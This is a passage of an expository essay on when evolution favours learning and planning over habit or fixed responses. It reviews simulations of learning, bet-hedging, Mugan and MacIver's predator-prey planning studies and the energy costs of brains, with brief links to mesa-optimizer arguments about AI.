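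In a second set of runs, the length of the learning period could also evolve. It settled at about 17 steps when the environment changed in every generation, and fell to zero when changes were small and rare. Where learning survived, its length hardly depended on how much or how often the environment changed. Networks that learned well stopped tracking these changes genetically and adjusted to them almost entirely by learning.

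Lifespan mattered more. Twenty steps of learning take up 4% of a 500-step life but 40% of a 50-step life. Learning was less likely to evolve in the shorter life, and where it did, the animals sampled fewer foods and made worse choices afterwards.

Kozielska and Weissing expected stronger selection for learning when only a narrow range of cues indicated good food, since mistakes would then do more harm. They were somewhat surprised to find that learning started to evolve less easily. Their explanation is that most of the foods sampled in such a world are almost worthless, so experience gives little information about where the good ones are, even though the need to learn is greater.

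The simulation is better evidence about when selection preserves learning than about how learning begins. When evolution started from a random network, the learning period could shrink to zero before the rest of the network had evolved to use it, so Kozielska and Weissing fixed the period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations. Researchers have since tested whether stability and reliability also govern how transformers, the networks behind most current language models, learn.

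In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (2019), Pontes, Mobley and colleagues studied how associative learning first evolves. Their organisms were short computer programs whose ancestor could only reproduce. Random mutations added, removed or replaced instructions, including ones for sensing and moving. Each organism had to follow a trail of nutrients, and numbers along the trail showed which way it turned. Organisms that found more nutrients and took fewer steps off the trail had offspring that reproduced faster.

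Patterns that were stable across generations led to reflexes, and patterns that varied across generations but held for a while within an organism's life led to learning, as Stephens's argument predicts. Learning required both kinds of pattern, because it was built out of simpler reflexes that had evolved earlier. Organisms that learned an association could not revise it later unless their ancestors had needed to do so.

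Learning was rare even in suitable environments. Lineages often found other flexible strategies, and learning had no great advantage over them, though the computation it required was not especially difficult. For example, an organism that steps back whenever it leaves the trail can recover from many wrong turns without knowing what the numbers mean. A good general rule like this raises $f$ in the inequality. The programming language could in principle express any algorithm, including search, but looking several steps ahead has little benefit on a trail where the turns are marked.

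### When competitors also learn

The inequality does not account for an environment that reacts to the animal. Other animals are often an important part of the environment, and they may be learning too. In *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) show that an animal with a fixed response can then do better than the learners around it.

In their example, five animals repeatedly choose between two actions, A and B, and each receives one point for every other animal that chose differently. The actions could be two feeding patches, where a forager does better if the others go elsewhere. If all five choose at random with equal chances, each averages 2 points. Now suppose one animal always chooses B while the other four learn from their rewards. The learners find B crowded and shift towards A until both actions pay them equally. If each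 learner chooses B with probability $p$, this happens when

$$3p + 1 = 3(1 - p)$$

The left side is the return from A, which comes from the animal that always chooses B and from the other three learners when they choose B. The right side is the return from B. The solution is $p = 1/3$, at which the learners still average 2 points. The fixed animal receives a point for each learner that chooses A. It averages more than they do, $4 \times 2/3$ or about 2.67 points, because the learners respond to its consistency by learning to choose A more often.

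McNamara and colleagues then let the learning rules evolve. In many of their games, selection moved the population towards a certain level of bias for one action over the other, but once it got there, animals with that bias did worse than animals with a stronger bias towards either action. This favours a split into types that learn differently. Predictability within a lifetime still matters in these games, but it comes partly from the animals themselves, and the most predictable animal can be the one that benefits.

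### Switches and bet-hedging

An animal or plant can also cope with change by switching between inherited settings, as the water flea does with its armour. This kind of plasticity needs no trial and error. But when change is too frequent, too large or too unpredictable, it can fail or do more harm than good, and other strategies can do better. The study *Is there plasticity in developmental instability?* draws this point from a 2015 paper by Botero, Weissing and colleagues.

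The simulation in *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* gives numerical values for these boundaries. One parameter measures how predictable the environment is, and another rises as the environment changes more slowly. When plasticity reduced fitness only slightly, some form of it consistently evolved if predictability was at least 0.3 and the second parameter was below 100. Reversible plasticity, which lets an organism change back, evolved when the second parameter was 10 or less. The values depend on the model's assumptions, but predictability and the speed of environmental change both mattered, as they do for learning.

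When no cue is reliable enough, a lineage can spread its risk, which biologists call bet-hedging. In one form of bet-hedging, a parent produces offspring that differ from one another, so that some will suit whatever conditions arise. The review *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* gives the example of plants in dry regions with sporadic rain. Water in the soil today is a poor guide to whether more will follow, so genetically identical plants can benefit from developing differently in the same conditions.

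A made-up plant shows why this works. Wet and dry years are equally likely. A seed that sprouts produces four new seeds in a wet year and dies without producing any in a dry one, while a dormant seed survives to the next year. If every seed sprouts, each leaves two seeds on average, but the first dry year ends the lineage. If half sprout, the number of seeds is multiplied by 2.5 in a wet year and by 0.5 in a dry one. One year of each multiplies it by 1.25, so the lineage grows.

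Suppose a cue predicts the coming year correctly 80% of the time, and every seed in a lineage follows it. The average return is 2.1, better than the 1.5 of the lineage that hedges. But in one year out of ten the cue wrongly indicates rain and every seed dies, which ends the lineage. The hedging lineage survives despite its lower average. Returns multiply from one generation to the next, so the long-run result depends on their geometric mean, which a single zero reduces to zero.

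The inequality for learning does not account for this danger because it uses ordinary averages. Averages work fairly well when each animal makes its own mistakes, as when a bird misjudges a berry, but they can be badly wrong when one misleading cue causes a whole lineage to err at once.

It can be hard to tell which strategy a species is using. In a 2012 model, *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty*, offspring often move between developing and facing selection, so the cues that shaped their development may no longer match their surroundings. High rates of movement together with large changes over time favoured extreme plasticity, even though movement made the cues less reliable. Relatives that developed in different places turned out different from one another, so some of them were likely to suit the conditions they ended up in. A plastic trait in nature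 is therefore weak evidence that the cues behind it are reliable.

Recent work on fruit flies adds evidence that predictability matters separately from the amount of change. In *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, flies that evolved under predictably fluctuating temperatures became better at surviving heat, while those that evolved under randomly fluctuating temperatures changed in how they reproduced instead. Those traits are not learned, but animals may also hedge with their behaviour. Maloney, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, note that flies with the same genes and surroundings behave differently, and that each fly's behaviour shifts over time without an external cue. They treat these random shifts as a possible way of coping with an unpredictable world. An observer who saw only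 the change in a fly's behaviour could easily mistake it for learning.

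## The view that planning pays only in certain tasks

Planning is better than habit when it improves an animal's choices enough to outweigh the extra resources it uses. The theory of learning does not specify which tasks meet this condition, but the laboratory of Malcolm MacIver, an engineer and neurobiologist at Northwestern University, has proposed an account of which tasks do.

On this account, planning is worthwhile when an animal can perceive far enough ahead, has time to compare its options, and faces too many possible futures for stored habits to cover. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, call a task "habitizable" if an animal can eventually do it by routine. A berry bush stays where it is, so an animal might plan its first route there and then repeat it. But a hunting predator moves in response to its prey,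 so the best escape route can change at every step.

### From water to land

Water absorbs and scatters light, so fish mostly see things that are already close. The supplement to Mugan and MacIver's paper gives calculated distances at which an eye could make out a black disk 30 cm across:

| Eye diameter | Coastal water | Very clear water | Air, in daylight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 7.2 m | 49 m | 480 m |
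| 20 mm | 7.5 m | 52 m | 801 m |
| 30 mm | 7.7 m | 55 m | 1,076 m |

Animals can see roughly a hundred times farther in air than in coastal water, but only ten to twenty times farther than in the clearest water. These figures are upper limits. For objects with less contrast, visual range in coastal and fresh water can shrink to about the animal's body length.

Tripling the diameter of an eye adds half a metre of visual range in coastal water and about 600 m in air, so large eyes are much more useful above the surface. In *Massive increase in visual range preceded the origin of terrestrial vertebrates* (2017), MacIver, Schmitz and colleagues studied fossils from around 385 million years ago and found that eyes tripled in size and moved to the top of the head long before fins became limbs. They suggest that these animals hunted like crocodiles, watching for prey on land from just above the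 waterline. One group later returned to living entirely in water, and its eyes shrank back to the usual size for fish, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Vision, Not Limbs, Led Fish onto Land 385 Million Years Ago* (2017).

Seeing further also gives an animal more time to react. A fish that sees two body lengths ahead and swims one body length per second has about two seconds. If it could see a hundred times further, it would have more than three minutes. Mugan and MacIver (2018), in *How sensory ecology affects the utility of planning*, point out that fish and amphibians have a pair of giant nerve cells, the Mauthner cells, that trigger a fast, stereotyped escape. Other land vertebrates have lost them.

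The fossils are good evidence about eyes but not about planning. According to EARTH Magazine's *Evolution of eyes, not limbs, led fish onto land*, MacIver himself said that effects on hunting and brain development are hard to quantify from fossils. Later reviews such as *From water to land* and *A short natural history of mental time travels* repeat the idea that long-range vision favoured planning, but they cite his group's work for it. The main evidence for this idea is a computer simulation.

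### A chase on a grid

Mugan and MacIver simulated a prey animal crossing a grid of 15 by 15 squares. The prey starts in the middle of one edge and tries to reach a safe square in the middle of the opposite edge, at least 14 moves away. A predator starts at a random position. Three-quarters of the time it heads straight for the prey, or for its best guess of the prey's position, and otherwise it moves at random. On average it moves 1.5 times as fast as the prey. The chase ends when the prey reaches safety, the predator catches it, or 200 steps have passed.

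One version of the prey plans by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that the game program AlphaZero also uses. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations of the chase. Each simulation starts from the predator's position or, if the predator is out of sight, a guess drawn from the places where it might be. The program tries moves for the prey and predicts how the predator would probably respond. When it reaches a new situation, it adds that situation to its search tree and plays out the rest of the chase with random moves. It then uses the result to update its estimates of how good the moves leading there were. Later simulations favour moves that look promising or that the program has seldom tried.

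The prey simulates a fixed number of states, at most 5,000, and then makes a real move, usually the one with the highest estimated value. The predator then moves and the search begins again. With four directions to choose from, 5,000 states are enough to examine every sequence of six moves ($4^6 = 4{,}096$), but not every route to safety.

The other version of the prey acts from habit. Mugan and MacIver gave it the paths on which the 5,000-state planner had survived in the same world. If the prey can see the predator at the start, it uses only paths that worked from that starting position. It picks one path and follows it to the end, whatever the predator does. If the path leads to safety, the prey becomes more likely to choose it again.

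In the first set of runs, the grid was empty, like open water, and the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Survival rose with visual range, and extra planning helped more at longer ranges. Yet habit did about as well as the 5,000-state planner at every range, with no statistically significant difference ($p$ between 0.20 and 0.74). The successful paths were nearly all alike, with the prey moving to a wall and following it, so a habit could repeat the routine that search had found.

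The second set used 200 random worlds with obstacles, in which the prey could see any distance unless something blocked its view. Mugan and MacIver measured clutter by entropy. If a share $p$ of the squares contains obstacles, the entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0 for an empty grid and 1 for a half-full one. "Middle" clutter is sparser than it sounds:

| Clutter | Entropy | Typical number of obstacles (225 squares) | Planning compared with habit |
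|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 13 | No significant difference ($p > 0.05$) |
| Middle | 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 to 35 | Planning better ($p < 0.0001$) |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 45 to 75 | No significant difference ($p > 0.05$) |

Mugan and MacIver plot the survival rates as curves without listing the values. The planner's curve peaks at middle levels of clutter. *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments* (Mugan and MacIver, 2019) contains an earlier version of the comparison. Its scale for average survival stops at 50%, so even the best planners died in about half of the chases or more. At low and high clutter, the tests could not distinguish habit from planning, which does not prove that the two were exactly equal.

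Dense clutter left only one or two usable routes, which the prey could follow by habit. In moderate clutter, the planning prey hid behind obstacles, circled them, or moved back and forth behind one until the predator committed to a path. The right move depended on what the predator had just done, so a path that worked in one chase could be fatal in the next.

The planner's advantage also depended on long sight. Mugan and MacIver took the 30 worlds with the most varied escape routes and let the prey see only one, three or five squares ahead. The planner's survival fell to a level not significantly different from that of prey using habit with full sight ($p = 0.28$). Mugan and MacIver still let the predator see any distance unless an obstacle was in the way, because otherwise the two animals hardly ever saw each other. In murky water both animals would be short-sighted, so this test probably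 exaggerates how much short sight harms the prey.

### Matching the grids to real habitats

To relate the grids to real places, Mugan and MacIver used lacunarity, which ecologists use to measure how uneven the gaps in a landscape are. A computer slides a box across a map and counts the occupied area $S$ at each position. Lacunarity is then

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{E}[S]^2} + 1$$

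Lacunarity is low when the cover is evenly spread and high when there are a few large gaps. Planning beat habit when lacunarity was between about 0.7 and 1.0 on the study's logarithmic scale. Modern coral reefs fall below this range, at 0.23 to 0.41, and seabeds with sparse seagrass fall above it, at 1.16 to 1.26. Mugan and MacIver conclude that planning gives little advantage in encounters between predators and prey in water.

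Their own list of land habitats makes the contrast less convincing. A Brazilian rainforest scores 0.23, an orchard 0.47, a meadow 0.63 and shrub rangeland 1.19. None of the nine habitats on the list scores between 0.7 and 1.0. The examples in that range come from satellite images of the Okavango Delta in Botswana, which resembles the surroundings of early hominins. Three of these images score 0.66, 0.72 and 1.00.

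Planning had a clear advantage when Mugan and MacIver compared all the simulated worlds in the range for land ($p < 10^{-9}$), but that range, 0.23 to 1.34, overlaps both ranges for water. The three groups contain 251 worlds in total, although the study generated only 200, so some worlds were counted in more than one group.

Some underwater habitats could also be suitable. Medium-sized patches of seagrass that cover 16% to 25% of the seabed have a lacunarity of 0.40 to 0.45, so a somewhat patchier seabed might fall within the band. The supplement notes that lacunarity also depends on the resolution and extent of the map. A reef that looks uniform on a survey map may look patchy to a small fish. The simulation is therefore better evidence that seeing far over patchy ground matters than that land and water differ in general.

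### An ideal planner against a blind habit

Unlike any animal, the planner had a complete map of the obstacles and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves, and the predator waited while the planner searched. Mugan and MacIver say the algorithm is not biologically feasible and treat its performance as an upper limit for animals. They gave the planner a perfect map so that the results would not depend on arbitrary assumptions about how the prey learned its surroundings.

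The prey that relied on habit had one advantage, because their paths came from the planner's successes. Mugan and MacIver chose the paths this way so that both kinds of prey would start with the same knowledge. But an animal that could not plan would have to find good paths by trial and error, and many of its errors would be fatal. The equal results in open and dense worlds therefore show that a habit can store a good solution there, but they don't show that an animal could have found it without planning.

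The comparison was also unfair to habit in another way. The rat with two cups in the earlier example chose again on every trip, but the habit prey ignored the predator once it had set off. A habit learner could instead store a value for each move in each combination of prey and predator positions. An empty grid has about 50,000 such combinations ($225 \times 225$), few enough for a computer to store easily. This learner would respond to every move of the predator without any search.

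The study did not include this competitor. Its planner did better at medium levels of clutter partly because it responded to the predator at all, so we cannot tell from the results how much of its advantage came from search. This is a serious gap in the evidence on mesa-optimizers, because a system that responds well without searching does not meet the definition.

The prey that relied on habit also had a separate collection of paths for each world, so the simulation did not test what happens when an animal enters an unfamiliar one. Hubinger and colleagues' argument from variety is about that case. An animal with a map but no stored path could still benefit from planning in a dense forest it had never crossed.

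A predator that learned might also change the results. If every prey animal follows the wall, a predator can wait there. Mugan and MacIver simulated planning only in the prey because simulating it in both animals would have taken too much computing power.

The simulation also did not model evolution. It estimates how much planning could improve survival under ideal conditions, but it does not show what resources a planning brain requires or whether selection could produce one in small steps. Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020) reports that MacIver and the neurobiologist Dan Dombeck had begun a follow-up study of small animals in a robotic arena with movable obstacles. Experiments like this could show whether real animals choose routes differently as the clutter changes.

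### Reef fish, octopuses and reptiles

Some reef fish do not seem to fit the account. Groupers hunt together with moray eels, which can follow prey into crevices. Mugan and MacIver mention this and triggerfish hunting as rare exceptions, since most studies of underwater predators describe reactive behaviour. Neither case shows that a fish simulates outcomes. A grouper, for example, could learn from reward that hunting near an eel brings food. But if reef fish do plan, then planning does not require living on land.

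Octopuses and other cephalopods are a more difficult case. They have large brains, and their eyes resolve far finer detail than those of most invertebrates, although water still limits how far they see. Mugan and MacIver noted in 2020 that nobody had measured how well cephalopods plan, but suggested that camouflage could favour planning at close range. An octopus that moves into a predator's view needs a suitable skin pattern ready, and it may have time to prepare one because the two animals change position slowly. If so, selection could favour planning in animals that can't see far, as long as they have time to plan.

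Jumping spiders can also see fine detail, and there is some evidence that they plan routes while stalking other spiders. Their prey usually sits still in its web, so the jumping spider has plenty of time. In the simulated chase, by contrast, planning helped because the predator kept moving.

Reptiles are the opposite kind of exception. They have lived on land and seen through air for as long as the ancestors of mammals and birds, yet there is less evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver offer three explanations. Researchers may not have looked hard enough, or reptiles' eyes may be too close to the ground to see over grass and shrubs. They favour the third, that planning benefits reptiles too, but not enough to overcome the limits of their brains. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead. Reptiles' brains are smaller for their body size than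 those of mammals and birds, and run more slowly because they are cooler.

Mugan and MacIver also think planning probably did not begin with chases of this kind. Early mammals may have relied heavily on smell, and their brains were already growing. They could have planned routes to stable food sources or around a predator's den, then turned the routes into habits. Planning against moving opponents would have come later, in animals that relied on vision. If so, moving onto land let some lineages see farther, but this became useful for planning only much later.

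### Choosing between habit and planning

An animal with both systems needs a way to decide which one controls its next action. In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain uses the system whose estimates of the available actions' values are less uncertain.

Planning and habit give uncertain value estimates for different reasons. Planning makes good use of limited experience, because one new fact about the world can change the value of every route that depends on it. But a long search has many branches, so the brain has to take shortcuts, which introduce errors however much experience the animal has. Habit estimates are unreliable at first, but they improve with practice and need no search.

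A made-up example shows how control would shift. Suppose that after $n$ trips the habit system's uncertainty is $1/n$, and the planning system's is

$$\frac{0.25}{n} + 0.05d$$

where $d$ is the number of steps it has to look ahead. Habit becomes the less uncertain system when $n$ exceeds $15/d$. If the reward is one step away, planning keeps control for the first 15 trips. If it is three steps away, habit takes over after five. A sudden change, such as a moved reward, would make the old habit values uncertain again and return control to planning.

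This fits a pattern in experiments with rats. After moderate training, rats press a lever less once they no longer want the food it delivers, but after long training they often keep pressing. The proposal also implies that planning can be common early in a task and almost absent later, so an experimenter who tests only well-practised animals may miss it. In 2011 Mehdi Keramati and colleagues added the time deliberation takes to the proposal. In their version, the brain plans only when the expected improvement in the choice outweighs the delay.

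Mugan and MacIver simulated a prey animal that switches between habit and planning. Their switching rule uses the layout of the world instead of a direct measure of uncertainty. It scores each square by how well connected the square and its neighbours are. The prey follows a habit through poorly connected squares, such as those along a wall, and starts planning when it is about to enter a well-connected area, where the predator could approach from many directions.

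In the 2019 version, the prey that switched between habit and planning acted on habit 75% to 85% of the time, and its survival rate was only 9% lower than with constant planning. The 2020 study again found no significant difference between switching and constant planning in the worlds where planning mattered most, but the result was fairly close to the usual threshold ($p = 0.09$), so switching may slightly reduce survival.

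The rule is compatible with Daw, Niv and Dayan's proposal but does not test it, because Mugan and MacIver designed the switch and the simulation did not measure how uncertain each system was. Their result suggests that an animal could get most of the benefit of planning while searching only a small part of the time, though it would still need a brain capable of the search.

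## The view that the cost of brains decides

The simulated prey that switched between habit and planning rarely had to plan, but a real animal that planned as rarely would still have to feed its whole brain all day. Some biologists think this energy demand explains why flexible cognition is uncommon. They argue that greater intelligence would help almost any animal, so its usefulness can't explain why only some lineages evolved it. In their view, only some lineages could get enough energy to support it.

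*The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022) lists cases that the benefits of intelligence don't explain. Group-living lemurs face social problems similar to those of monkeys but have clearly smaller brains. Lizards and snakes with larger brains do not live in more complex habitats than those with smaller ones. *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* (Isler and van Schaik, 2014) suggests that most animals would benefit from being smarter if larger brains cost nothing, and that researchers should therefore give more attention to the costs.

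Most of this research measures brain size rather than planning, although primate species with larger brains tend to perform better on various cognitive tests.

### What an animal has to pay for

In their toy model, Hubinger and colleagues counted the bits that the base optimizer needs to find a search procedure. This is an acquisition cost. Once selection has found a mechanism, every animal that inherits it must also grow the neural tissue and survive while learning to use it. After that, the animal has the running cost of keeping and using the mechanism.

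Maintaining brain tissue takes a lot of energy even when the animal is doing nothing. An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20–25% of its energy at rest, or 300–375 kcal a day for someone who uses 1,500 kcal a day at rest. According to *Understanding Human Physiological Limitations and Societal Pressures in Favor of Overeating*, the brain uses only 8–10% of daily energy in other primates and 3–5% in other mammals.

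The brain's energy supply also has to be constant. A starving animal can burn fat, but Heldstab and colleagues report that this can meet only 60–70% of the brain's needs. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* explains that the body also cannot reduce the brain's share during a famine. Interruptions generally do lasting harm, so an animal needs enough energy for its brain even on the worst days of the year.

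A brain's size is only a rough guide to how much energy it uses. *From fossils to mind* reports that the human cerebellum contains roughly 80% of the brain's neurons but uses about 10% of its energy, while the cerebral cortex contains roughly 20% of the neurons and uses nearly 60% of the energy. By these figures, the average neuron in the cortex uses about 24 times as much energy as the average neuron in the cerebellum.

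Growing a brain takes an even larger share of the body's energy. When the connections in a child's brain are forming fastest, the brain uses more than 60% of the body's resting energy, which slows the growth of the rest of the body. Each generation has to use this energy again to build the brain, even though selection may need to find a good design only once.

Researchers disagree about how much extra energy hard thinking takes. Isler and van Schaik write that the brain's energy use varies only slightly between activities. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* describes evidence on both sides. Blood sugar stays stable while people do mental tasks, yet such tasks deplete glucose in particular parts of animals' brains, and scans of people show local increases in activity. These findings could all be right if the local increases use little energy compared with the whole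 brain. *Neuroscience of Behavior* attributes a substantial part of the brain's total energy use to activity that maintains plans, predictions and goals even when the body is still. If so, some of the energy that planning requires is part of what the brain uses continuously. Planning also takes time, as when a rat stops at a fork in a maze.

Animals that have to learn are incompetent at first. Mery mentions bumblebees, which need practice before they can handle a new kind of flower efficiently, and young birds that die because they are bad at finding food. A larger brain tends to lengthen this period. Heldstab and colleagues found that infants of large-brained primates take longer to learn hand and finger movements, mainly because they start later. For most of its development, such a brain can hardly benefit the animal enough to make up for the energy it uses.

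### When a stored answer is better

A hypothetical bird illustrates how the energy a brain uses affects the choice between a stored response and a computed one. The bird makes 40 choices a day about where to feed. In 30 of them, habit gives the best answer. In the other 10, working out the consequences brings in 5 kilojoules (kJ) more food on average. Each computation uses 0.5 kJ, including lost feeding time, and the extra brain tissue uses $M$ kJ a day whether or not the bird computes anything.

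Compared with a bird that relies on habit and lacks the extra tissue, one that computes every answer gains

$$10 \times 5 - 40 \times 0.5 - M = 30 - M$$

and one that computes only the 10 useful answers gains

$$10 \times (5 - 0.5) - M = 45 - M$$

| Upkeep of the extra tissue ($M$) | Computing every time | Computing only when useful | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kJ | +10 | +25 | Computing when useful |
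| 40 kJ | −10 | +5 | Computing when useful |
| 60 kJ | −30 | −15 | Habit alone |

Switching saves 15 kJ a day but does not reduce $M$. At 60 kJ, the bird does better with habit alone, even though computing would improve ten of its choices every day.

A long youth makes computing less worthwhile. Suppose the bird must feed the extra tissue from hatching but can use it only in the last two-thirds of its life. The average gain from computing when useful falls from $45 - M$ to $30 - M$, so tissue that uses 40 kJ a day is no longer worth having.

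The number of useful computations depends on the conditions in the earlier theories, such as how often situations are new and how far ahead the animal can see. The energy the tissue uses then determines whether that number is large enough. Energy is also only an imperfect measure of fitness. A single computation that saves the bird from a hawk could outweigh years of the tissue's energy use, and a bird that takes in more energy than it uses over a year can still starve in a bad week.

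### Paying with a smaller gut

In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed an explanation of how human ancestors got enough energy for their growing brains. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet the two species appeared to use similar amounts of energy at rest per kilogram of body weight, as *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates* recounts. If the total had not risen, some other part of the body had to be using less. The digestive tract also uses a lot of energy, and ours is smaller than expected for a primate of our size. Aiello and Wheeler's expensive-tissue hypothesis is that a better diet allowed the gut to shrink, which freed energy for a larger brain.

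They supported this with data from 18 species of monkeys and apes, in which larger brains went with smaller guts. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested the idea on 100 species of mammals, including 23 primates. They compared brains and other organs with each species' fat-free body mass, so that body fat would not make a brain seem relatively small. If the hypothesis held across mammals, species with large brains for their size should have small guts.

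*Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* reports that Navarrete and colleagues found no negative correlation between brain size and the mass of the digestive tract or any other organ that uses a lot of energy. They did find that larger brains were associated with smaller fat stores. Fat uses little energy, but it is heavy to carry and makes an animal easier to catch. Heldstab and colleagues suggest that some species survive lean periods on stored fat, while others use their brains to find alternative food. Humans have both large brains and a lot of fat, perhaps because walking on two legs is efficient and hunting and gathering provided a lot of energy.

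A comparison between species can miss a real trade-off. Richer families often have both bigger houses and bigger cars, although each family could afford a bigger car if it spent less on its house. Similarly, a species with a rich food supply might have both a large brain and a large gut. Isler and van Schaik note that a proper test would also need a measure of each species' total energy use. They reject the expensive-tissue hypothesis as a general principle in mammals, but accept that it may be right about humans. The hypothesis also has some support in other animal groups. For example, *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* found that larger brains went with smaller guts among cichlid fishes in Lake Tanganyika.

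Later measurements cast doubt on the hypothesis's premise that human energy use had not risen. After adjusting for body size and activity, *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (2016) found that people use about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. At the same energy use per gram, a brain a third the size of ours would use 100–125 kcal a day instead of 300–375. The extra 200–250 kcal is less than the 400 kcal difference between people and chimpanzees or bonobos, so human ancestors could have fueled their larger brains without cutting the energy used by the gut.

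### More food, or slower growth

Isler and van Schaik's expensive-brain hypothesis allows for more ways to meet a larger brain's energy needs. They propose that a lineage can evolve a larger brain if it permanently takes in more energy or uses less for other functions such as digestion, movement, growth or reproduction. Suppose an animal takes in 100 units of energy a day and its brain uses 10. To support a brain twice the size, it could raise its intake to 110, cut the energy it uses for reproduction from 30 to 20, or do some of each.

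Several comparisons fit the first route. Mammals that eat fruit, insects or meat tend to have larger brains than those that eat grass or leaves. In a sample of 1,104 mammal species, hibernators, which eat little or nothing for months, had smaller brains for their size than relatives that do not hibernate. But causation between diet and brain size could run in either direction, because better food can supply the energy for a larger brain and a smarter animal can find better food.

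The second route fits the finding that mammals and birds with large brains for their size develop slowly, start breeding late and breed less often. Among migratory birds, the species that fly farthest have the smallest brains. Help with the young can reduce the trade-off between brain size and reproduction. Heldstab and colleagues report that care from fathers probably drove brain enlargement in mammals more than care from other helpers, perhaps because fathers help more reliably. Some lineages may have no workable route to a larger brain. For example, if predators kill most members of a small species whatever those animals do, a long childhood is too dangerous.

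In the broadest recent test, *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) examined two predictions of the hypothesis. They first used data on 2,580 species to ask whether animals with larger newborns have larger brains as adults. Parents of a larger newborn have supplied the energy for more of its early growth, which should leave it more energy for its brain. After controlling for adult body size, they found this relationship in mammals, birds and cartilaginous fishes such as sharks and rays, but not in cold-blooded species that abandon their eggs.

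The second prediction concerned temperature. When a cold-blooded animal cools down, its brain's energy use falls much less than its whole body's, so the brain uses a larger share of the animal's energy. Across 1,059 species, those with warmer bodies tended to have larger brains, and newborn size had a stronger effect on brain size in warmer animals. This agrees with Mugan and MacIver's suggestion that reptiles' brains limited how much they could gain from planning, although Song and colleagues studied only brain size.

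Another of their results weakens the case for the first route. Basal metabolic rate, the energy a body uses at complete rest, had no direct effect on brain size in either birds or mammals. Isler and van Schaik had reported that differences in this rate explained up to 35% of the variation in relative brain size among primates, but earlier studies did not control for body temperature. However, basal metabolism is only part of the energy an animal uses in a day, so the new result does not rule out that animals fuel larger brains by taking in more energy.

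The hypothesis is difficult to refute because an animal could free up energy for a larger brain in so many ways. Researchers have found that larger brains go with smaller guts in frogs and toads, smaller flight muscles in birds, smaller testes in bats and less fat in mammals. None of these trade-offs holds in every group, and someone who tests enough organs will eventually find one that fits. Fossils can't settle the matter either because, as *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* points out, they don't record how much energy each organ used. The predictions about newborns and temperature are more persuasive because they apply to vertebrates in general and could easily have failed.

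### Breeding for brain size and for learning

Selection experiments can test more directly whether evolving a larger brain has disadvantages. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred guppies, small freshwater fish, for brain weight relative to body length. They founded two lines from each of three populations of 75 breeding pairs, one from the offspring of parents with relatively large brains and one from the offspring of those with relatively small brains. They let each pair breed before weighing the parents' brains, because weighing a brain means killing the fish. By the fifth generation, relative brain size differed by 15.4% between the two kinds of line, and the number of neurons differed by 11.9%.

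The large-brained fish had smaller guts, as the expensive-tissue hypothesis predicts, and the females had fewer offspring. In a later experiment, reported in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, large-brained females also grew more slowly in the ten weeks after birth. Fish from both kinds of line were equally ready to feed and digested their food equally well. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, however, reports stronger sexual traits in large-brained males. All these comparisons are between lines bred for large brains and lines bred for small ones, so some of the differences may come from changes in the small-brained fish.

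The benefit to the fish is less clear. Large-brained females did better in a learning task, but the biologists Healy and Rowe disputed that this showed larger brains improve learning. Kotrschal and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* later reported an experiment with 96 females on a task in which the rewarded option repeatedly switched. Learning from reward would be enough for a task like this, so the guppies provide no evidence about planning.

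Aiello told National Geographic (*Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*) that she was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and wanted similar work on mammals such as mice. Researchers have since bred mice for high or low basal metabolic rate. According to *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* (2025), the mice with high rates had better cognitive abilities but no larger brains, and their neurons showed signs of using more energy. Better cognition can therefore increase an animal's energy use without any change in brain size.

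In honeybees, brain size and energy use per gram of brain can change in opposite directions. *Brain energy metabolism as an underlying basis of slow and fast cognitive phenotypes* reports that bees with a "fast" cognitive style had larger brains and a higher overall metabolic rate, but used less energy per gram of brain. Most of the debate about brain costs has concerned vertebrates, as *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* (2026) points out, so its conclusions may not apply to insects.

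Mery and Kawecki's fruit flies are better evidence about the drawbacks of learning, because the experimenters selected for learning rather than brain size. They put 10 eggs from a high-learning or control line in a small vial with 10 eggs from a white-eyed laboratory strain, then counted the adults of each eye colour to measure how well the larvae competed. With 125 mg of yeast, about 70% of the larvae survived whichever line they came from, and the experimenters found no disadvantage for the high-learning lines. With 50 mg or 25 mg, high-learning larvae competed less well than control larvae ($p = 0.004$ and $p = 0.012$).

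Crosses between lines within each group gave the same result, so inbreeding was not the cause. Mery concludes that flies with the genes for better learning have this disadvantage whether or not they ever use the ability. He suggests that their larvae may put more resources into neural tissue, but the experiment did not test this.

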